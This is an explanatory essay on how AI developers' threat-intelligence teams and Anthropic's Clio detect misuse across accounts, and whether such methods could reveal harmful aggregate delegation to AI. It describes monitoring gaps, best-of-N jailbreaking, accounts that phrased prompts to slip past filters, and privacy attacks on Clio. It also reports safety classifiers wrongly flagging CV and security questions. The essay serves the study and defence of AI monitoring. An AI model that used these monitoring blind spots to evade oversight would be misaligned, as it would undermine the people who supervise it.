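# Cross-account detection of AI misuse as a precedent for spotting harmful patterns of delegation

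## What a developer can see and what aggregate delegation means

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and offer them to users, employ threat intelligence teams that look for people using the models to do harm, try to identify them, and ban their accounts. These teams have exposed influence operations, fraud networks and campaigns to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk, often by linking activity across many accounts and sessions. An account is a registration through which somebody uses a model; one person may hold dozens, and one account may serve thousands of people. A session is one continuous conversation, or one run of an AI agent, in which the model normally has no access to other sessions. Descriptions of these investigations often include the claim that no single conversation revealed the misuse. This is true of some cases, but in others one conversation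 was incriminating enough.

Scattered evidence is also a problem in a different debate, about what happens to a society whose members hand more and more of their work to AI. Delegation here means giving a task or a decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself. Nearly every such act is harmless, and many are useful. The worry is about the aggregate delegation pattern, which is the pattern that many separate acts form together and whose effect doesn't show in any single act. Misuse investigators have practice in finding harm scattered in this way, so their work is an obvious precedent, though it may be a poor one because people who delegate lawfully hide nothing, seldom coordinate and break no rule.

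Suppose 2,000 local councils each hold a public consultation, on a bypass or a library closure for example, and each asks an AI model to summarise the residents' comments and rank them by importance. Every request is lawful and useful, since a summary helps a planning officer who has 900 comments to get through in a week. But suppose most officials then stop reading the comments themselves. They now learn what residents think through only a few models, and if those models give a low rank to certain comments, perhaps rambling ones or ones in poor English, officials across the country will overlook the same kinds of comment. Officials had blind spots when they read the comments themselves, but these varied from council to council.

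### The developer's records

In principle, the developer could notice much of this. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company collects from people who use services such as ChatGPT: name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history; the prompts and files they submit; and, from the browser or phone, the IP address, device identifiers, time zone and time of each request. The company also receives information from outside security partners and monitors content for misuse. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists much the same data, and according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, since July 2026 the company may also ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. Payment and device details can be more useful to an investigator than the prompts, because two accounts that share a bank card and a device probably have the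 same owner.

The model has far less information than the developer. Its input in a session consists of the user's messages, its own earlier replies, any files or search results added along the way, and standing instructions from the operator, a business that builds its own product on the model. The input normally excludes payment details, IP addresses and other people's sessions. Some products can keep details between chats, as ChatGPT does if the user chooses, but this memory serves only one user. When a council submits its 900 comments, nothing in the model's input indicates that 1,999 other councils have made the same request.

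Business customers are harder to monitor because many of them reach the model through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which automatically sort text into categories such as suspected fraud. Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic's version of this arrangement still keeps the classifier results, so the remaining record shows roughly whether a request was flagged.

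In 2026 this became a point of competition between the two companies. Anthropic now requires data retention for its strongest models. Business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. OpenAI agrees about the problem but proposes a different remedy. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated checks compare related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own machines, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's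 staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The company was testing this with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September.

Both arrangements look for misuse across more than one request, but neither seems likely to flag the councils. An alert has to fit a category of suspect activity, and summarizing opinions about a library fits none. The developer might not even see 2,000 separate customers. If a software firm sells a consultation tool to 700 of the councils and calls the model through its own account, the developer sees those 700 as one busy client and perhaps has no stored text.

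### The investigation cycle

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* outlines how such a team works. The cycle begins with detection through automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to establish what the actor was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they also work out who is behind it. They ban the accounts to disrupt the operation, and use what they have learned to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. When it seems relevant, they share their findings with governments, partner organisations and the public.

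Every step of the cycle after the first depends on there being a culprit. Attribution would be easy for councils that sign up under their own names, but it would be useless because none of them has done anything that warrants a ban.

### How harmless acts might add up

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more strictly than the everyday sense above, as allocating a task and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. Formally, the councils transfer none of these, because officials still make the decision. But an official who reads only the ten top-ranked comments has let the model decide which residents are heard, while remaining responsible for the result. The everyday sense is more useful for studying aggregate patterns because it also covers cases where authority shifts without anyone deciding that it should.

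*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough shifts of this kind could make people permanently lose their influence. On its account, economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and the soldiers and clerks can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them.

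If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition drives this change because firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people did. The economy and the state also can't be relied on to correct each other's problems. For example, if the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens will depend on the state for money while the state no longer needs their work. That would repair the economy but make politics more fragile.

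Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even become rich, but lose influence over the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears wealthy. Both can happen through individuals and institutions following their local incentives, without a power-seeking AI or a human conspiracy for a threat intelligence team to find.

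Kulveit and colleagues specifically mention public consultations, which they think may lose effect as the state needs less cooperation from its citizens and gets better at anticipating resistance. Something similar happens in the invented councils for a more ordinary reason, which is that officials no longer read the responses. This is one step in a long argument, and even if real councils behaved this way, most of the other steps would still need their own evidence.

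### Doubts about the argument, and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, contains some of the strongest objections. It concedes that wages may vanish, but argues that people will still own capital and collect the income from it, and that governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. It also argues that people with money will still decide which films and ideas find a market. The author cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would drift into losing power when they all have truthful AI advisers, and thinks it far more likely that a small elite will hold nearly all the power. The author guesses that, in a world that has solved the technical problem of aligning AI with human intentions, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe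 caused by misaligned AI.

This is a serious reply to the claim that all of humanity will lose its influence. But it does little for the residents in the example, who own no AI company and have lost their influence whether it went to machines or to a handful of officials and executives.

The same notes contain a more fundamental objection. Human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and well-aligned AI might do better, so refusing to hand over decisions could itself be the mistake. An official who used to give up after the first hundred comments may now get a fair digest of all 900, in which case delegation has increased the residents' influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of chatbots, holds that deferring to an AI is neither a sure sign of disempowerment nor a problem in itself. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research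 question how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. A tally of councils that delegate therefore can't show whether delegation raises or lowers residents' influence. Better evidence would be whether the councils' decisions still change when the comments change.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. Jedlička objects that in gradual scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to why checks between systems may backfire, and they expect AI-equipped security forces to blunt protest. But a trend can provoke its own reversal, provided people notice that something is happening.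 Jedlička would answer that people react more to their interpretation of a change than to the change itself, which is probably true and is also a reason to want good measurements.

On the other side, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a feedback loop to the original argument. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its capacity for judgement weakens, which makes the next delegation look rational. Eventually, people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer hold the actual power. This could happen in the councils, where a planning officer who has not read a consultation in five years may struggle to tell a good summary from a bad one. It remains an empirical question how fast such skills decay and whether anyone would maintain them.

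Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the possibility seriously but point out that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For the councils, this means asking whether they keep the original comments, whether a resident can insist that a person read hers, and whether they could do without the model next year. The answers depend on the councils' procedures and staffing, which a developer can't see in its logs.

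### Linking and counting

People who talk about "detecting patterns" often conflate two activities, linking and counting. Linking means showing that several accounts, sessions or outputs belong to the same actor. Counting means estimating how common a kind of use is, without identifying who is behind it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of data thieves and extortionists who used the company's model Claude, each apparently with its own tools and routines. Investigators at Anthropic linked the groups by their shared approach and aims, and concluded that they were parts of one operation run by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective. The finding is limited to those groups and doesn't show how common such theft is among Claude's users. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so they are not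 a representative sample.

Developers can count conversations even when they can't link them to users. To learn what share of councils let an AI rank their comments, an analyst needs a fair sample of conversations, a reliable way to recognise the task, and a figure for the total number of councils. The analyst doesn't need names, and the developers' privacy rules reflect this. OpenAI strips personal identifiers from the data it uses to study how people use its services, and commits not to restore them unless the law requires it. The older Anthropic policy has a different rule for content that the company's systems flag as a possible violation. Anthropic detaches this content from the user's ID to train classifiers, but may reattach it to enforce its rules.

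Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose for tracking disempowerment are counts or proportions, and none identifies a culprit. They include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content that people still create, and the role of AI in forming policy.

Confusing linking with counting causes errors in both directions. The 2,000 councils might well show up as a cluster, a group of similar accounts, because they use the same software firm's template and face the same statutory deadlines. An investigator used to fraud cases could mistake that similarity for coordination. Conversely, a long record of exposed networks can't be used to estimate how much misuse exists, because nobody knows what share of the networks investigators found. Most of the misuse cases in the following sections involve linking,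 while the studies of lawful delegation involve counting. Anthropic built Clio, which sorts conversations by subject and hides their authors' identities from the analyst, for counting, and then found that it could also help with linking.

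## Clio and the accounts that all asked for search keywords

In late September 2024, staff at Anthropic identified a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search keywords. Website owners routinely request these because the right keywords help a page rank higher in Google's results. No individual conversation broke the company's rules, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced the tool that exposed the network. The accounts stood out because so many asked about the same topic with similar prompts.

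Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations". *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) gives several reasons for building the system. Users' messages are often private, no team of people could read millions of them a day, and some would distress whoever had to read them. Tests before a model's release also cover only the problems that somebody anticipated.

### How Clio sorts conversations

An analyst starts with a sample of conversations, perhaps a million. A small, cheap version of Claude answers a fixed question about each one, such as what the user is asking for. It must use at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. Tamkin and colleagues call each extracted attribute a facet. A simple program can extract some facets, such as the number of turns in the conversation. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user wanted a caption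 for a video about why local businesses should use video marketing. The model summarized this as a request for a social media caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A separate model produces these lists, and it gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. "Suggest keywords for a page about garden sheds" and "which search terms would bring buyers to a shed shop?" have few words in common, but their embeddings would be close. Each summary is therefore a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the distance between two points indicates how different the summaries are. The analyst's question determines whether Clio groups conversations by, for example, their subject or the way people phrase their requests.

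The next step, k-means clustering, divides the points into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres.

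K-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any natural ones. Tamkin and colleagues treat conversations as a continuum and use k-means to divide it into neighbourhoods. A cluster is therefore evidence that some conversations are similar, not that the people behind them are connected. The paper omits the values of k because a spammer who knew them could estimate how much traffic a network of accounts can send before it forms its own cluster.

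A larger version of Claude then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that it can pick out what distinguishes the group.

A big run can produce thousands of clusters, which is too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses the embeddings to sort the clusters into groups of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each group, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until few enough categories remain at the top. Each level is smaller than the one below it by the same ratio, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and ten categories at the top has 100 categories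 in the middle. The video caption went into a cluster of social media captions, then into social media content, and then into digital marketing. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map, and can colour it by another facet, such as language.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for extracting the facets. At that price, a developer can afford to look for patterns often.

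### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 chats whose topics they already knew. They listed 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent subcategories, opening requests and then whole chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. On a similar set of chats about subjects such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the categories.

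Invented chats are probably easier to sort than real ones, since Claude wrote them to fit a category. But Clio also did well on real traffic, where reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. All these tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, not what share of coordinated networks it would catch, so the only evidence that it helps link accounts is the cases that Anthropic chose to publish.

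For the privacy audit, another model scored material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (the text could identify an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored below 4. The model had scored 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

### Keywords, role-play and resold access

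Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which a suspicious cluster led to bans. Each time, a few authorised members of the company's Trust and Safety team reviewed the cluster and investigated the accounts.

In the keyword case, the cluster was a reason to look further but weak evidence of misuse. *Clio* (Willison, 2024), a software developer's summary of the research, lists digital marketing and search optimisation as 3.7% of Claude use at the time. Most people who asked for keywords were presumably ordinary marketers, and marketing students with the same homework might have formed a cluster too. The investigators had to add evidence that the accounts were working together. The research paper doesn't describe this evidence, though shared payment details, devices or timing would be the obvious kind. The investigators also needed a rule that the network had broken, and Anthropic's Usage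 Policy forbids coordinated abuse of the platform even when every request is acceptable by itself.

A blog post also called *Clio* (2024) quotes a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that the accounts worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's normal filters. If so, the operators' attempt to hide was another clue.

In the role-play case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, which the Usage Policy prohibits. Unlike in the search-keyword case, a reviewer could have seen the violation by opening any one of these conversations. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these accounts because they were acting together.

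In the resale case, heavy traffic from several accounts suggested a breach of the rules, and investigators concluded that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. The buyers' conversations may have been innocent. This case also needed less linking between accounts, because the offence was one account serving many unauthorised people.

Several of these operations used formats that would have defeated a search for identical text, but Clio grouped them anyway because it compares meanings.

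Anthropic also used Clio when its staff didn't know what to look for, such as after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude judged whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered the ones that did. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibits. A similar screen could pick out conversations in which an official asks for a summary of residents' comments, though reviewers would find no prohibited use in them.

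### Research runs and safety runs

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards every cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. According to Willison, the goal is at least 1,000 users per cluster. Anthropic tells its users that employees doing this kind of work have no access to raw conversations and look only at broad patterns. The published research also excluded business customers, so it would have missed any council that used Claude through a software firm's product.

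For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Safety analyses can also include some API traffic, but not traffic from certain customers with zero-retention agreements. A minimum of 1,000 users hides a support group of 40 patients, but it would also hide a network of 40 accounts that safety staff need to find.

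### False alarms and what Clio cannot show

Anthropic's staff also used Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers made systematic mistakes in some clusters. They flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because the personal details in a CV made the request look like an attempt to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They missed many translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play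 on sensitive themes.

The comparison uses Claude's ratings as ground truth. In a check on 200 conversations, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human judgements. That level of agreement is good enough for finding clusters to review, but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular person broke a rule.

When Anthropic published this work, it did not automatically act against accounts based on Clio's clusters alone. The manual check suggests why. If a cluster held 10,000 conversations and 3% of them did not clearly belong, an automatic ban would hit the accounts behind about 300 misplaced conversations, along with anyone in the cluster for an innocent reason, such as the marketing students.

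Better models might reduce sorting errors, but Tamkin and colleagues also list limits that come from Clio's design. Clio can't establish what a user intends, especially if the user spreads a task over several companies' models. It can't find rare events, because a single case of extreme misuse doesn't form a cluster. It also can't show what people do after a conversation ends, which is a serious gap for the study of delegation. Clio could show that officials often ask for ranked summaries of residents' comments, but not whether they also read the comments themselves.

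### The privacy debate

Tamkin and colleagues raise most of the obvious objections to Clio themselves. Private details might slip through every layer of protection, particularly if the layers fail in the same way. Someone could use Clio for surveillance, and users might find it invasive even if no one did. Anthropic responds with regular audits, strict limits on access and data retention, and openness about the tool's existence. The company also consulted civil society groups during development, and Clio doesn't support analysis by geography.

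Group privacy is a harder problem, because a summary can expose a community without identifying any of its members. Suppose a cluster showed that speakers of one minority language ask unusually often about avoiding deportation. An official might then start treating all speakers of that language with suspicion. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say their privacy evaluations suggest it is unlikely. That reply is weak because those evaluations scored whether a text could identify people or small groups, so a description of a large community would pass.

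Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says in its privacy threat model that such research is meant to find patterns in large anonymous populations, and that these patterns become a privacy harm only when a group is so small that membership exposes individuals. Anthropic leaves other concerns about groups to the design and approval of each study. This division of labour is at least clear, but it means that the protection of a large minority depends on the judgement of whoever approves the study.

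Researchers at Google objected to the kind of protection that Clio offers. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, point out that it depends largely on a language model obeying an instruction to leave out private information, and that a future model might obey less well. They built an alternative with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record has only a limited effect on the probability of any result. Here a record is one conversation. Let M be the method, x and x′ two datasets that differ by one conversation, and E any set of possible outputs. Then the guarantee is

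Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure and ε sets the strength of the protection. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, one conversation can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 4, the factor is about 55.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise at several points. It uses a noisy form of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200 for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it can't repeat secrets from them.

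Urania's output loses detail as its privacy protection gets stronger. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified imitation of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The score was 0.723 with very weak privacy and 0.078 at their strongest setting, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Even that setting had a total ε of at least 4, which is a loose guarantee. The guarantee also applies to single conversations, so a person with hundreds of them gets less protection.

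Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report that when language models compared the two kinds of summary, they preferred the private ones up to 70% of the time. However, both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately, so the preference doesn't show that the private summaries were good. Knop and Liu also describe a test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the imitation of Clio, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores are close to guessing, so the test is weak evidence about which system is safer in practice.

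A later attack was more successful. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. Their attacker was an outsider who knew a few facts about a patient, could add conversations to the pool and could read the published summaries. With Clio running on Qwen models, the attacker in the worst case recovered the patient's illness in 65% of chats, and was almost always right when naming one with confidence. With Claude models the recovery rate was 17%, and it fell to 2% in a pool of 100,000 chats, even though the attacker there knew more about each patient. Clio's built-in privacy check passed all 163 revealing summaries that the researchers tested it on.

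Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on Urania. With ε at 25, weaker protection than real systems normally use, the share of confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%. Kairouz co-wrote both papers and so has some stake in the comparison, but the result is what one would expect from the mathematics.

### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

In 2025 Anthropic described a related method for monitoring computer use, called hierarchical summarisation. It summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can judge the activity as a whole. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

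Google went further in separating counts from people. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, Google's transcription app for Pixel phones. Phones whose owners have agreed to share data send encrypted transcripts to a server, which can decrypt them only inside sealed hardware that Google's staff can't access. A model there sorts the transcripts into categories, such as business meetings or reminders, and the system releases only totals with random noise added. The differential privacy guarantee covers each user's whole contribution, with ε set to 1 in the published example. Outsiders can inspect the code, though the hardware has known weaknesses. Google can learn how common business meetings are among the transcripts, but investigators can't use the system to trace a suspicious category to an account.

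Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Some of the studies looked at how people delegate work. The teams received cluster descriptions and totals, but no conversations.

Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. In its threat model, Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the dates or the research question in advance, and the conversations would have to survive random sampling and human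 review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could know the design in advance. They also cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely send Claude huge numbers of conversations. They are right that the audit didn't test this kind of attack. But the success rate of their attack fell steeply as the pool grew, and the pilot's samples were larger than any pool they tried. The danger to an average user was therefore probably small.

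Anthropic's guidance for the outside teams also advises researchers to measure how common something is with fixed categories, and to use the open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. One reason is that Clio's instructions slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps investigators but makes ordinary use look worse than it is. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, and the roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations that cover several topics still go into one cluster each.

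Research runs can still lead to enforcement. When a run finds a cluster that describes a violation, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, but identifying the accounts requires a separate investigation with access to individual records. Clio can count uses or link accounts, depending on which safeguards its operators leave on.

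## Influence operations found by OpenAI and Anthropic

Each of the Clio investigations began with a group of similar conversations. Influence operations have mostly been found in other ways. When OpenAI and Anthropic say what first led them to an operation, it may be an outside tip, a burst of near-identical articles, or "internal detections" that they don't describe further. In some of the best-documented cases, the operators revealed their operations by asking the model to polish reports to their superiors.

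An influence operation is an attempt to change what people believe or do by deceiving them, usually about who is speaking. Many rely on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which operators use multiple accounts together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. For example, one advertising agency may run a hundred profiles that appear to belong to ordinary voters.

A social media company usually notices the profiles in an influence operation after they have started to post. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 report on misuse that an AI developer may catch the operators earlier, while they are still planning the campaign and writing its material. But the developer cannot see where the material goes after the model produces it, so investigators search the public internet for matching text, read press reports and exchange data with other companies.

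Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale published by the Brookings Institution that measures how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. In Category One, the material stays on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms but doesn't spread among real users. In Category Three, it reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream news outlets carry it. OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to an operation that drew a public response from a politician. Category Six is for effects such as a change in policy. An operation can therefore get a high rating without reaching a large audience, and the scale doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

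### Operators who described their own work

OpenAI discovered the largest campaign in these reports through a single ChatGPT account. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the account's user to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

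Other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. According to the user, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. They ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and used more than 100 tactics, such as forging documents and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended.

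OpenAI's staff checked these claims against public evidence. The Takaichi report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and they found this rare phrase on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes about Takaichi. Another prompt used the phrase "pro-Japan exhibition hall" to describe a website that published dissidents' personal details. The same words formed the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to an older Chinese operation in 2024. A third prompt described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such obituaries in 2023.

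None of the posts that OpenAI found appeared to come from its own models. OpenAI's records contained only one user editing reports, so a search for clusters of similar conversations would have missed the campaign. The contents of those reports revealed the campaign and also suggest that it achieved little online. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

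Operators in Russia were just as careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a campaign in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark", much of which aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operatives wanted a shortcut, as many users of AI do, and that it helped get them caught.

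The operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through a fake persona called Mia Clark. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and recruited local people to do research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that these employees "had no idea" they were working for a Russian operation. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' original work.

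The employees resemble lawful delegators more than anyone else in these cases does. They did honest work that served a purpose nobody had told them about. But someone did intend that purpose, so investigators had a culprit to look for.

The operators also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish article about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. The operation received its Category Five rating because of this response. On other occasions, however, the operators took credit for events they had not caused, so such internal reports are poor evidence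 of what people achieved, even though they are good evidence of what people intended.

Anthropic found similar lapses in three accounts that it links to Iranian state propaganda institutions. The users registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. But they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

### Matching text in public

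OpenAI's February report also describes "Fish Food", a set of ChatGPT accounts with links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, and none of those accounts declared a connection with Rybar. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got only 57, so the difference probably came from audience size and not from the writing.

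Only the developer could have had this evidence. OpenAI's records showed that all six tweets came from one prompt, but their wording differed, so a search on X for copied text might not have connected them. Six strangers would be unlikely to write the same texts as the model by chance, and they had not simply copied one another, since each account posted a different tweet from the batch.

Still, the match proves only where the text came from. OpenAI could not establish how it reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material from other sources. One person may have run all six accounts, or Rybar may have supplied six sympathisers with text to post. The user's other prompts reveal more about their aims. In one, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious of the user's projects had an estimated budget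 of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of these plans were carried out on the ground.

A campaign called "Trolling Stone" is closer to what people usually imagine as cross-account detection. Users who were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay generated articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish supporting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Different ChatGPT accounts generated some of the comments under a single post, and the comments usually replied to articles that the operation had also generated. Some of the articles appeared on six Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets and were all created within the same two days in October 2025. Of the four pages that displayed their managers' locations, three listed all three countries and one listed only Pakistan and Uruguay.

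The users also passed instructions to each other. A Russian speaker asked ChatGPT to translate one set into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. The instructions covered how many posts to make each day and how to make fake accounts look convincing. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four because a few regional news sites in Argentina published its articles, although its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions.

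Matching text can also lead investigators to material that no AI model wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, and led to a website with copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national sovereignty that rated Russia favorably. OpenAI's models had not generated the website's content. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that some researchers listed by the institute said it had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

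### Seventy websites and 29 accounts

On 11 September 2025, a group of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, all within three minutes. Anthropic calls this case GTG-54002, one of the codes it gives to groups that misuse its models.

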